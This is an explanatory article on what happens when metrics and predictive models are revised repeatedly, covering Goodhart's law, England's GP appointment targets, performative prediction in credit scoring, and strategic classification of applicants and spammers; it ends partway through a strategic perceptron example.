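# Convergence, cycling and path dependence when benchmarks and metrics are revised repeatedly

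## The revision loop and the ways it can end

A measure, or metric, is an observable quantity that someone rewards or uses for decisions in place of what they actually want, the goal. Exam marks stand in for learning, a benchmark score for the ability of an AI system, and a waiting time for access to a doctor. People and systems that gain from a good score look for ways to improve it, and some of those ways do little for the goal. Whoever set the measure then usually revises it, those being measured adapt to the new version, and the loop repeats. The loop may reach the goal, settle at a stable point that misses it, keep cycling, or end somewhere that depends mostly on where it began.

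### A target for doctors' appointments

General practice in England is a public example of the revision loop. The goal was for patients to be able to see a doctor when they needed one. The government measured this by speed, and its standard was that a patient should be able to see a health professional within 24 hours and a general practitioner (GP, the family doctor) within 48. *Improving access for patients*, a questionnaire study of practice managers, reports that from 1 April 2004 practices received a payment if they could show they met this standard.

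*Patient experience of access to primary care* (Kontopantelis, Roland and Reeves, 2010) reports that many practices began to match appointments to demand day by day, and that many also cut back substantially on appointments that patients could book ahead. Practices probably did this because appointments kept for same-day callers helped them meet a 48-hour target, unlike those booked more than a week ahead. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter complained about this to the prime minister, Tony Blair, on television. *The Blair backlash* (Fitzpatrick, 2005) treats that episode as the origin of the next revision.

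Estimates of how common the problem was vary by source. *Too few GPs real cause of appointment chaos* (Public Finance, 2005) reports a survey of 117,000 patients which found that 30% could not book more than two days in advance. Local health authorities put the share of patients who got an appointment within the time limit at about 99%, yet 12% of patients in the survey said that they had not. Official figures in Ward's *The patient will see you now* suggest a smaller problem, with the share of surgeries that allowed no advance booking at all falling from 7.7% in December to 3.6% in March. These figures need not conflict with the survey's 30%, since a surgery that released a few advance slots a week would count as allowing advance booking even if most of its patients could not get one.

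The Department of Health then changed the measure. Its new scheme paid practices for letting patients book ahead as well as for seeing them quickly, using figures from a patient survey. Kontopantelis and colleagues report that in the 2007/08 round, 86.2% of patients who had tried to get an appointment within about two days succeeded, compared with 76.0% of those who had tried to book further ahead. The 24% who failed to book ahead is lower than the 30% of 2005, but this is weak evidence that the revision worked, because the two surveys differed and only about 41% of patients answered the later one. The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, had also objected in 2005 that the real cause was a shortage of GPs, in which case a new measure would mostly move the same appointments between this week and next.

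There is even some doubt about whether the first version did harm. *Access or continuity*, a systematic review, describes two comparisons with different results. One, of three practices, found that limits on advance booking made it harder for patients to see the doctor of their choice. In the other, researchers posed as patients at 48 practices and found no such difference.

The revisions are continuing. From 1 April 2026 practices must deal with every clinically urgent request on the same day, and the score is the share of appointments logged as urgent that took place on the day of booking. Pulse's *NHS England confirms how it will measure same-day urgent GP access target* adds that each practice decides for itself which patients are urgent. A practice with 100 urgent appointments, 90 of them on the day of booking, scores 90%. If it logs the ten late ones as routine, it scores 100%, but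 no patient sees a doctor any sooner. It is not yet clear whether practices will do this. The motive is weaker than in 2004, because the government dropped a proposed incentive scheme after consultation.

### Goodhart's law

The first half of the loop is usually called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart first observed this in monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The familiar wording comes from Marilyn Strathern, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes when it applies the law to AI benchmarks.

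Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models harder optimization of a measure as looking only at cases in which the measure exceeds a higher and higher threshold. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that whether the goal still rises with the measure in those cases depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy between goal and measure has the heavier tail, meaning that it takes extreme values more often. If the goal does, a very high score mostly reflects real achievement and optimization remains useful. As the tail of the discrepancy grows heavier, a very high score comes to reflect mostly error. Further optimization is then at first useless and later harmful, meaning that the expected value of the goal falls as the score rises.

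Everything so far concerns one measure under growing pressure. Revision replaces that measure partway through, which raises the question of how the system changes over many replacements.

### A map that settles, cycles or runs away

Call the rule that takes the present measure, by way of the response to it, to the next measure the revision map. A toy version with a single number shows most of what can happen:

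x(t+1) = 12 − b·x(t)

Read x(t) as the reward that version t of some measure attaches to a result, and 12 as the reward that its designer would choose if nobody reacted. A bigger reward provokes more gaming, so the designer sets the next one lower. The constant b is the strength of the response to the measure. Starting from x = 0:

| b | Successive values of x | Fixed point | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
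| 0.5 | 0, 12, 6, 9, 7.5, 8.25 | 8 | closes in on 8 |
| 1 | 0, 12, 0, 12, 0, 12 | 6 | alternates for ever |
| 1.5 | 0, 12, −6, 21, −19.5, 41.25 | 4.8 | swings ever wider |

A fixed point is a measure that revision leaves unchanged. Here it is the solution to x = 12 − b·x, which is 12/(1 + b). Every row has a fixed point, so we can't tell from its existence whether revision will reach it.

What decides that is how the map treats distances. Start the process from two different values and compare them a round later: the gap between them is b times what it was. With b = 0.5 the gap halves every time. A map that shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a constant factor is a contraction, and Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that, under mild conditions on the space, a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that every start leads to it. For straight-line maps there is an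 explicit formula, which QuantEcon's *Dynamics in One Dimension*, a lecture in economics, derives. In the present notation it reads

x(t) = (−b)^t · x(0) + 12 · (1 − (−b)^t)/(1 + b)

The starting value appears only in the first term. When b is below 1, that term shrinks toward zero, and so does the effect of the starting value.

At b = 1 the gap stays the same size, so the sequence cycles, meaning it keeps returning to, or near, earlier values. The starting value now determines the size of the swing. From 4 the sequence runs 8, 4, 8, 4, and from 6 it does not move. From 0, the average over many rounds is 6, the fixed point, although no single round produces that value. It therefore matters whether a claim of convergence is about the average or the last iterate, which is the value after the latest round. This distinction also matters for learners in zero-sum games, discussed later.

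With b = 1.5, each revision overshoots by more than the last, and by the second round the reward has become a fine. Real rewards have limits, and a strong response that reaches them can produce a lasting cycle instead of ever-larger swings. The standard economic example is the cobweb model, which QuantEcon's *The Cobweb Model* sets out for soybeans. When the price is high, farmers plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. They then plant less, and the price rises again. Supply in that model levels off at both extremes, so the price stays within bounds, and from most starting prices it ends up in the same persistent cycle. A process can also move irregularly within limits, as the map 4x(1 − x) does. Started at 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and continues irregularly, always between 0 and 1.

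Smaller steps can make an overshooting process converge. In the cobweb model, the swings shrink when farmers move their price expectation only part of the way towards the latest price. The same happens in the toy map if b = 1.5 and the designer moves only halfway from the current reward to the one the map prescribes. The rule becomes x(t+1) = 6 − 0.25·x(t), and from 0 the values run 6, 4.5, 4.875, 4.78, approaching the same fixed point, 4.8, that full steps move away from.

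### Settling in the wrong place

Revision can converge to a reward that is not the best one for the goal. Suppose the best reward is 10. With b = 0.5, revision converges to 8 from any start, which is 2 short. More rounds or smaller steps do not help, because both lead to the same fixed point. The third revision, at 9, is closer to 10 than the fixed point is, so a designer who stopped there would have done better than one who continued.

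The designer can reach 10 only by changing the map. Replacing 12 with 15, for instance, moves the fixed point to 15/1.5 = 10. Choosing 15 requires knowing b beforehand, so the designer has to predict how people will react instead of observing their reaction afterward.

In game theory, a best response is the action that does best against what the other side is doing now. When payment depended only on the 48-hour figure, holding slots back for same-day booking was plausibly a best response for many practices. A designer who picks the measure that best suits the latest behaviour is also best responding. If both sides keep doing this, they stop only at a fixed point, where neither wants to change. The designer can instead act as a leader, who commits to a measure first and anticipates the follower's reaction. The leader's best commitment is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist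 Heinrich von Stackelberg. If the follower has a single best response to each measure, a leader who knows those responses can always commit to the measure at the fixed point, and so does at least as well as the alternating process would, and often better. For predictive models that change the behaviour they predict, the corresponding terms are performatively stable, for a model that retraining leaves unchanged, and performatively optimal, for the model that does best once the reaction is taken into account.

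### When the start decides

A contraction has only one place to end. Other maps have several, and then history matters. Take

x(t+1) = 3x(t)² − 2x(t)³

for x between 0 and 1. It has three fixed points: 0, 0.5 and 1. A start at 0.4 gives 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and falls towards 0. A start at 0.6 gives 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and rises towards 1. The point at 0.5 is a watershed: a process that begins there exactly will stay, and the smallest nudge sends it to one end or the other.

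The map above can describe many institutions choosing between two measures, A and B. In each round, every institution asks three others, chosen at random, which measure they use and adopts the majority answer. If a share x uses A, the chance that at least two of the three do is 3x²(1 − x) + x³. Kang and Rivera (2019), in *Best-of-Three Voting on Dense Graphs*, study this process on networks, with colours in place of measures. They prove that if each member starts with one colour with a probability somewhat above one half, and everyone has enough neighbours, that colour almost certainly takes over the whole network, in a number of rounds that grows very slowly with the network's size. The formula is exact only when the samples do not overlap, and much of their proof goes into showing that the overlaps do not change the outcome.

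The merits of A and B appear nowhere in this. If B serves the goal better but A starts at 60%, A wins.

This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the starting point or past events as well as present conditions. The timing of an intervention matters as well as its size. If someone persuades a fifth of all institutions to switch to A when its share is 0.4, the share rises to 0.6 and A goes on to win. The same effort four rounds later raises the share from about 0.1 to 0.3, and A still dies out.

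### Three separate questions

When a measure is revised repeatedly, there are three questions to ask: whether the revisions settle, whether they settle near the goal, and whether the starting point matters. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others. Proving that a revision map is a contraction shows that the revisions settle and that the starting point doesn't affect where, but not that they settle near the goal. A process with two stable outcomes may settle every time, yet end near the goal only from the starting points that lead to one of them.

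The second question is the hardest to answer from records of real revisions. Anyone can compare successive versions of the appointments target, which are on paper. But even the government could learn whether patients were able to see a doctor when they needed one only through surveys and returns. These are measures themselves, and in 2005 the survey and the returns gave conflicting results.

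## Credit scoring models retrained on the behaviour they cause

A bank that predicts who will default also affects who defaults. When its model rates an applicant as high-risk, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Applicants also react, for instance by closing credit lines to look safer. Eventually the model no longer fits the people it scores. The bank then fits a new model to recent data, people react to that one, and the bank has to retrain again.

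Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalised this loop in *Performative Prediction* (2021), and later work builds on their formulation. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Here the model is the measure, and retraining is the revision map. Their main theorem gives a condition under which that map is a contraction.

### The condition for settling

A model's parameters, θ, are a list of numbers, such as the weights a credit score puts on income and open credit lines. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying a model with parameters θ always produces the same distribution of data, D(θ). This distribution map includes all the ways people react to the model, whether they game the score or default because of a high interest rate. The assumption excludes gradual adaptation and reactions that depend on earlier models, both of which are covered in later sections.

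Retraining, or repeated risk minimization, is then the rule

θ(t+1) = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t))

where the loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error. Whether the rule settles depends on three constants:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data react. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The difference between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which someone would have to move the data points to turn one set into the other.
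- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If a data point or the model moves by d, the slope changes by at most βd.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum amount of curvature. Moving away from the best model by d raises the slope by at least γd.

If a bank deploys model θ in one town and a model at distance d from θ in an identical town, the data from the two towns differ by at most εd. Because the loss is smooth, the slopes of the two towns' average losses, measured at the same model, differ by at most βεd. The first town's slope is zero at its best new model, so the second town's slope there is at most βεd. The second town's slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from its minimum, so its best new model is at most βεd/γ from the first town's.

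One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, and by Banach's theorem retraining converges to a single performatively stable model from any starting model. At a factor of 0.5, ten rounds bring the bank's model about a thousand times closer to the stable one. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) construct a problem on which retraining converges no faster, which proves that this rate can't be improved without further assumptions.

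These results assume that the bank sees the whole distribution. Perdomo and colleagues show that with a finite sample each round, retraining still gets within any chosen radius of the stable model with high probability, provided that ε is below half the earlier threshold and the samples are large enough. The sample size in their theorem is very large, though. For data with ten features and one outcome, halving the radius multiplies the sample size by about 2^11, or 2,048. Smaller samples may well be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

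### Retraining that never settles

If the data change too abruptly in response to the model, there may be no stable model. Suppose a forecaster announces a number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 0.5 and 1 if θ is lower, as when drivers avoid a road because of a forecast traffic jam. Retraining from 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on indefinitely, and every forecast is off by 1. Always announcing 0.5 would give a loss of only 0.25, the lowest possible. The condition fails here because the outcome jumps at 0.5, so no finite ε bounds the response.

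Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss has too little curvature, even if the outcome reacts only slightly to the model. In another example from the same paper, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. If the current θ is slightly above zero, y is also positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Moving to −1 makes y negative, so the next retraining gives θ = 1. The model then alternates between −1 and 1, however small ε is. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining stays there only if it starts there.

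The third kind of failure occurs when feedback is too strong. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so with an outcome of 1 + εθ the threshold for ε is 1. At ε = 1 no stable model exists, and retraining from 0 gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. At ε = 2 there is a stable model at −1, but retraining from 0 moves further from it at each step, giving 0, 1, 3, 7. Perdomo and colleagues add a case in which a kink in the loss, which violates the smoothness assumption, causes an oscillation. Together the examples prove that none of the assumptions can be dropped from the theorem, although retraining may still converge in a particular problem that violates one.

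### Stable models and optimal models

A biased coin shows how far the stable model can be from the best one. Say that a bank has two groups of customers, X = 1 and X = −1, and that the probability of default is

0.5 + (0.2 + 0.25θ)·X

The bank's model predicts 0.5 + θX. If it predicted the same risk for everyone (θ = 0), 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default. The larger the difference the bank predicts between the groups, the larger the real difference becomes, perhaps because the bank charges the first group more.

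Retraining sets the next θ to 0.2 + 0.25θ. From 0 this gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625, and the values approach 0.267. At that point the bank predicts a 76.7% default rate for the first group, and 76.7% of them default. Yet the loss would be lower at θ = 0.4:

| θ | Predicted default rate, first group | Actual default rate, first group | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.267 (stable) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
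| 0.4 (optimal) | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The average squared error has two parts. If the true probability is p, the first is p(1 − p), the unpredictability of the outcome itself, and the second is the squared gap between p and the prediction. At the stable model, the gap is zero and the unpredictability is 0.179. At the optimal model, the gap adds 0.01 to the error, but the exaggerated predictions push default rates towards the extremes, which lowers the unpredictability to 0.16. Retraining cannot reach this model because each round treats the data as fixed and reduces only the gap.

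The bank probably should not want the "performatively optimal" model. The model is optimal only in that it minimises prediction loss, which is itself a measure, and its loss is lower because more people in the riskier group default. If the goal is for customers to repay, making defaults more predictable does not help.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the coin example, if θ can be anything from 0 to 1, L and γ are both 2 and the bound is 0.5, while the actual distance is 0.133. The bound is useful when ε is small compared with γ, but here it is half the width of the range of possible models.

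A stable model can even be the worst one available. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome be y = 0.75θ, and let the loss be ½θ² − yθ. Here β and γ are both 1, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, and θ converges to 0. But once the data have reacted, the loss of model θ is ½θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Starting from θ = 1, each round of retraining raises the loss, from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and so on towards 0.

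The reason is the same as with the coin. This loss equals half the squared prediction error minus half the squared outcome, so it falls when predictions are more accurate and also when outcomes are larger. Retraining treats the outcome as fixed, so the bank improves only accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that the loss after the reaction can curve downward in this way even when their convergence condition holds.

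When applicants best respond to a published classifier, a setting known as strategic classification, the performatively optimal classifier is exactly the Stackelberg equilibrium.

### The credit simulation

To test the theory, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 records from a public credit dataset. About 45% of the people in it had defaulted. Each record has ten features, and the simulated applicants could manipulate three of them: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they have. The lender used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default. A penalty on large weights, known as regularization, supplies the strong convexity.

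An applicant who wants to look safer shifts each of the three features by ε times its weight. A larger ε makes manipulation easier, so applicants do more of it. The manipulation does not change whether they repay.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. In a version with only two features, both open to manipulation, the models settled close to the optimum when ε was small and oscillated when it was large.

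The theoretical condition held at only one of the values tested, ε = 0.01. The penalty gives a γ of about 0.054 and β is at least 2, so the threshold γ/β is at most 0.027. Applicants hardly game the model at ε = 0.01. The features have a standard deviation of 1, so an applicant who faces a weight of 1 on a feature shifts it by only a hundredth of a standard deviation.

The condition seems stricter than this problem requires. The researchers also tried a lender who takes one small step towards a lower loss each round instead of refitting completely. None of the tested values met the condition in the theorem for that method, yet the method still converged at the small ones. The experiment doesn't show how sensitive real applicants are, because the records are real but the researchers chose how applicants react.

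### Stable models that are hard to find

When the factor ρ = εβ/γ is above 1, the contraction argument no longer works, but a stable model may still exist. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the sensitivity is finite and the parameters stay within a closed and bounded range. A bank might then hope to find one by a cleverer method than retraining.

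*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is PPAD-hard in general almost as soon as ρ passes 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds it quickly in every case. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is among the hardest problems in the class. The result holds even when the loss is squared error and the data shift linearly with the parameters.

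The problem becomes hard at some ρ above 1, and how far above depends on how exactly the model must be stable. For a tolerance of τ, there are hard cases with ρ no higher than 1 + τ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 when τ is 0.001. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for a narrow band of ρ closer to 1, where plain retraining may fail.

The proof hides a difficult problem inside a gentle reaction. Take any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and suppose that the best model after deploying x is

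(1 − λ)·x + λ·T(x)

with a small λ. Each round of retraining then moves the model only a little, and ρ is barely above 1. But a model that this rule leaves unchanged must satisfy x = T(x), so whoever finds it has solved the original problem. Small steps made the overshooting reward in the previous section converge. Here they leave the fixed point just as hard to find.

A related result concerns the number of retraining rounds rather than computing time. If a bank can learn how borrowers react only by deploying a model and refitting it, then in the worst case the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, whatever method it uses to choose the next model. For a bank whose rounds each take months, this is arguably a more serious obstacle than computing time.

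Both results concern worst cases, and credit scoring may not be one. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find stable models in ordinary strategic classification, and suspect it may be easier. But they prove that the problem is PPAD-hard when the institution also sets the cost of manipulation, for instance through audits and penalties.

Earlier work showed that finding the best classifier against strategic applicants is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for it. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it is PLS-hard to find even a local optimum, meaning a classifier that no change to a single person's label would improve. PLS covers searches in which every step is an improvement but reaching the end can take an extremely large number of steps.

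### A stable signal under strong feedback

A more optimistic result appeared six months later in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Hardt (2026) proves that retraining with enough regularization converges even under arbitrarily strong positive feedback, provided that some part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model.

His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions. Suppose the average watch time is

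α·f* + b·f

where f* is the quality of the video, α is its influence, f is the current prediction and b is the strength of the feedback. (Hardt writes β for b, but it has nothing to do with smoothness.) The platform minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which keeps predictions small. The best new prediction is then

f(t+1) = (α·f* + b·f(t)) / (1 + δ)

With α = 1, b = 3 and δ = 6, predictions that start at zero move to 0.143f*, 0.204f*, 0.230f* and 0.242f* over the first four rounds, approaching 0.25f*. Each round multiplies the distance to that limit by 3/7. Without the penalty, the factor would be 3 and the predictions would grow without bound.

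The same contraction argument applies here, with the penalty adding curvature. Anagnostides and colleagues considered the same remedy and warned that more regularization can remove the meaningful equilibria. In the example, the penalty does replace the equilibrium, but this improves the ranking. The stable point moves from −0.5f*, where predictions match outcomes exactly but the best videos come last, to 0.25f*, where the platform ranks the videos by quality.

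The penalty makes predictions less accurate. When the platform predicts 0.25f*, people actually watch for f* + 3·0.25f* = 1.75f*, seven times as long as predicted. The following table shows the result for several penalties when f* has an average squared size of 1. The error is the part of the squared error that comes from the gap between the prediction and the average outcome.

| Penalty δ | Factor per round | Fixed point | Actual watch time there | Error |
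|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (runs away) | −0.5f* | −0.5f* | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.86 | 2f* | 7f* | 25 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.25f* | 1.75f* | 2.25 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.056f* | 1.17f* | 1.23 |

If the platform predicted zero for every video, its error would be 1, which is lower than its error at any penalty that makes retraining converge. The converged model therefore ranks videos well but forecasts badly. The platform can correct the forecasts by multiplying the small predictions by 1 + δ, as long as it still ranks videos by the original predictions and the multiplied figures do not affect what people see.

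Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from two rounds of retraining. In the example, the prediction first rises by 0.143f* and then by 0.061f*. The second rise is 3/7 of the first, and multiplying by 1 + δ = 7 gives b = 3. The designer in the previous section had to know the strength of the reaction before choosing a better rule, but here it can be calculated from two revisions. The method works only if the reaction stays the same between rounds.

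If only the ranking matters, the platform doesn't need a penalty. It can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that, for any positive b, the direction of the predictions then converges to that of f* unless they start in exactly the opposite direction.

The good ranking depends on equal feedback for every video. If one video has quality 1 and feedback strength 3, and another has quality 0.8 and feedback strength 5, then at δ = 6 the predictions settle at 1/(7 − 3) = 0.25 and 0.8/(7 − 5) = 0.4, so the worse video ranks first. Raising the penalty δ to 20 restores the right order, with predictions of 0.056 and 0.05. Hardt proves convergence for unequal feedback too, but the limit no longer necessarily points in the direction of the stable signal. This matters for gaming, because some features are much easier to manipulate than others.

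The stable signal may also not be the goal. It is the part of watch time that does not depend on the prediction, which could be quality or a misleading title.

The two papers are compatible because they study different problems. Hardt's predictions can take any value and the outcome depends on them linearly, so finding a stable point means solving a set of linear equations, which computers do quickly. In the hard cases of Anagnostides and colleagues, the reactions can also be linear, but the parameters have limits. A method then has to determine which parameters are at a limit at the stable point, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Hardt also adds a penalty, which moves the stable point instead of finding the original one.

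### Keeping old data

Keeping some of the data from earlier rounds can also stabilise retraining. With squared error and equal amounts of data from the last two rounds, the new model is the average of the two that the bank would have fitted to each round separately. In the previous section, the reward that followed 12 − 1.5x swung ever wider. If the designer responds to the average of the last two values instead, the reward runs 0, 12, 3, 0.75, 9.19, 4.55, 1.70, 7.32 and slowly approaches 4.8, because the swings partly cancel. When feedback reinforces itself, as with 1 + 2θ, averaging only slows the growth.

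Khorsandi and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, averaging the last two datasets lets them guarantee convergence at feedback up to about 1.155, rather than 1. They measure sensitivity differently from Perdomo and colleagues, so this figure does not apply to ρ. Under the original assumptions, they prove that in the worst case no mixture of past datasets can multiply the distance by less than ρ/2 per round. Using old data also cannot lead to a better final model, because the stable models remain the same.

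In one credit simulation, rejected applicants reapply with new values for the features they can change. Retraining the model on two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, especially in the early rounds. Adding more datasets reduced the change further, but by less each time, while computing time and memory grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

Keeping old data can slow convergence when the data contain the model's own output. Hardt considers language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If half of each round's training text is fresh human writing and half comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the human distribution halves every round. If developers instead keep all earlier text and add equal amounts of both kinds, the distance shrinks roughly as 1/√t after t rounds, so a tenfold reduction takes about a hundred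 times as many rounds.

### Several predictors at once

Banks usually have competitors. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several predictors that forecast the same outcome, as hedge funds do with a price. Each forecast pushes the outcome away from the predicted value, and S is the sum of these influences. Each predictor adjusts its weights slightly every round instead of retraining fully, and the size of the adjustment depends on a step size η.

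In this model the stable point is also optimal, and the predictors generally converge to it if the steps are small enough. But for any fixed step size, the process can become chaotic once S exceeds a certain level. Piliouras and Yu prove this for predictors with two features and equal step sizes. Chaos here is meant in Li and Yorke's sense, which requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close again and again but keep separating.

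In their simulation a single number p describes the model, namely its weight on the first feature, and the stable point is 0.7. The update is

p(t+1) = p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(20η(1 + S)(p − 0.7)))

With S = 14 and η = 0.05, a process that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472, and continues irregularly. With η = 0.01, it moves to 0.53, 0.65 and 0.68, and approaches 0.7. A single predictor with the same influence that refitted completely each round would alternate between 1 and 0. The step size alone determines whether this process converges, moves chaotically or cycles.

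One predictor with a large influence is enough to cause chaos, and so are many predictors with small influences. Piliouras and Yu point out that even if each predictor is cautious, this doesn't prevent chaos if the number of predictors keeps growing. At η = 0.01, the formula above stops converging to 0.7 once S exceeds about 47. If every predictor has an influence of 1, the 47th to enter the market can destabilise a process that was stable with 46, even though none of the others has changed its method.

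## Applicants and spammers who learn while the classifier learns

In strategic classification, people spend effort or money changing their features to get a better decision from a classifier. A loan applicant might open several credit cards to raise their credit score without becoming any more likely to repay, and a spammer might reword an email to get it past a filter even though it is still spam.

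A common model gives a favourable decision a value of 1 and subtracts c for each unit of distance by which a person changes their features. A rejected person then moves to the nearest point the classifier accepts if it is less than 1/c away, and otherwise stays put. A small change in the classifier can therefore make an individual's response jump, so the contraction condition of the previous section may fail.

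Most work on the subject also assumes that people respond fully to each new classifier before the next one arrives. In practice they need time to find out what works, and the classifier may change while they are still learning.

### Fast and slow spam filters

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, let both sides learn at their own pace. They divide time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side updates once, and then the faster side updates many times.

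One of their examples is a spam filter. If an email provider leaves each filter in place for many months, spammers can try one wording after another until they find what gets through. The provider learns how well each filter works against spammers who have fully adapted to it. By comparing these results, it reaches its own leader equilibrium, the filter that does best once the spammers have responded.

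Now suppose the provider retrains every two hours and the spammers change their emails once a week. The provider retrains 84 times in each epoch, so the filter adapts to a new wording long before the week ends. The clicks that the spammers count at the end of the week depend mostly on the retrained filter, so they do best by choosing the wording that leads the provider to the filter most favourable to them. This makes the spammers the leader and the provider the follower, and the process ends at the spammers' equilibrium.

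To act as a leader, the provider must update the filter more slowly than the spammers adapt and also account for their reaction in its updates. If it only waits for them to adapt and then refits the filter to their latest emails, it is retraining as described in the previous section, which can at best reach a performatively stable filter. In the method that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, the provider makes a small random change to the filter, measures the loss after the spammers have adapted, and uses that loss to decide which way to move. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, also study a leader that learns more slowly than the follower and accounts for the follower's reaction in its updates. They prove that play converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium when one side's gain is the other's loss. For other games, they prove only local convergence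 to such an equilibrium.

The guarantees for the spam filter also have limits. For the slow provider, Zrnic and colleagues assume that the loss after the spammers' response is a convex function of the filter, with no misleading local minima. Their bound on the average excess loss then shrinks with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving it takes 16 times as many. If an epoch lasts a month, the bound after 16 years is half the bound after one year, although a real filter might improve faster. For the fast provider, the theorem covers the average loss over many very long epochs and doesn't guarantee that the last iterate settles.

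### Why both sides may prefer the agents to lead

It seems natural that the provider should want to lead, but Zrnic and colleagues give two examples in which both sides do at least as well when the agents lead. The simpler one is a linear regression. Say that a bank predicts an outcome from one feature whose true weight is 1, and that applicants can all raise this feature by up to 3 units. With a feature that has mean 0 and variance 1, and no other noise, their formulas give:

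| Who leads | Shift in the feature | Bank's weight | Applicants' gain | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the bank commits to a weight first, each extra unit of shift increases the applicants' gain, so they use all 3 units. The bank expects this and chooses a low weight. When the applicants move first, they know that the bank will respond to a shift of m by refitting its weight to 1/(1 + m²). Their gain is then m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1, so they shift by only 1 unit. They hold back for much the same reason as workers who fear that good results will raise their targets, a case covered later.

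This example depends on the bank's formula having no constant term. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so a bank that could subtract a constant would cancel the shift and lose nothing under either order.

Their logistic regression example is more realistic in this respect, because only people whose true label is negative, such as spammers, can manipulate their features. These people all shift their features by the same amount and in the same direction, up to a fixed limit, without changing their true labels. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead, whatever the original data look like.

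They then simulated this with 100 data points and 50,000 epochs, with the faster side updating 200 times per epoch. With a manipulation limit of 2, both sides did better with the agents leading when 10% or 50% of the cases were true positives. The order made no difference in the long run when 90% were true positives or when the limit was 1. In a second version, agents had no fixed limit but incurred a penalty that grew with the size of the shift. Both sides again did better with the agents leading when the penalty was low, and the advantage shrank as the penalty rose.

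If spammers adapt once a week, 50,000 epochs would take about 960 years, so these results describe the process's long-run tendency rather than what a provider would see. The model also treats all spammers as a single player. One spammer among thousands barely affects the retrained filter, so that spammer has no reason to hold back. If all applicants in the linear example reason this way, they shift by 3 units and the bank's refitted weight is 0.1, the same as if the bank had led.

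The agents probably have to coordinate in order to lead, and some do. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who log off together to create an artificial shortage and return once the algorithm has raised fares.

### A perceptron that never stops making mistakes

When one side adapts much faster than the other, it can finish adapting before the other changes. A classifier that changes after individual decisions may never settle.

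The perceptron, a learning algorithm, keeps a list of weights w and accepts a person with features x if the weighted sum w·x is at least zero. If it wrongly rejects someone, it adds that person's features to the weights, and if it wrongly accepts someone, it subtracts them. When nobody manipulates their features and some choice of weights separates the people who should be accepted from those who should be rejected, with a gap between the two groups, the perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes.

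Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *The Strategic Perceptron*, show that this guarantee fails when people can move. In their example, A is at (−1, 0) and C at (−0.5, −1), and both are unqualified. B, at (0, −1), is qualified. Each can move by up to 0.5. A arrives first, and after that B and C take turns:

| Weights | Arrival | Features shown | Decision | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
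| (0, 0) | A | (−1, 0) | accepts, wrong | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | B | (0, −1) | accepts, right | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | C | (0, −1), after moving | accepts, wrong | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | B | (0, −1), too far away to move | rejects, wrong | (1, 0) |

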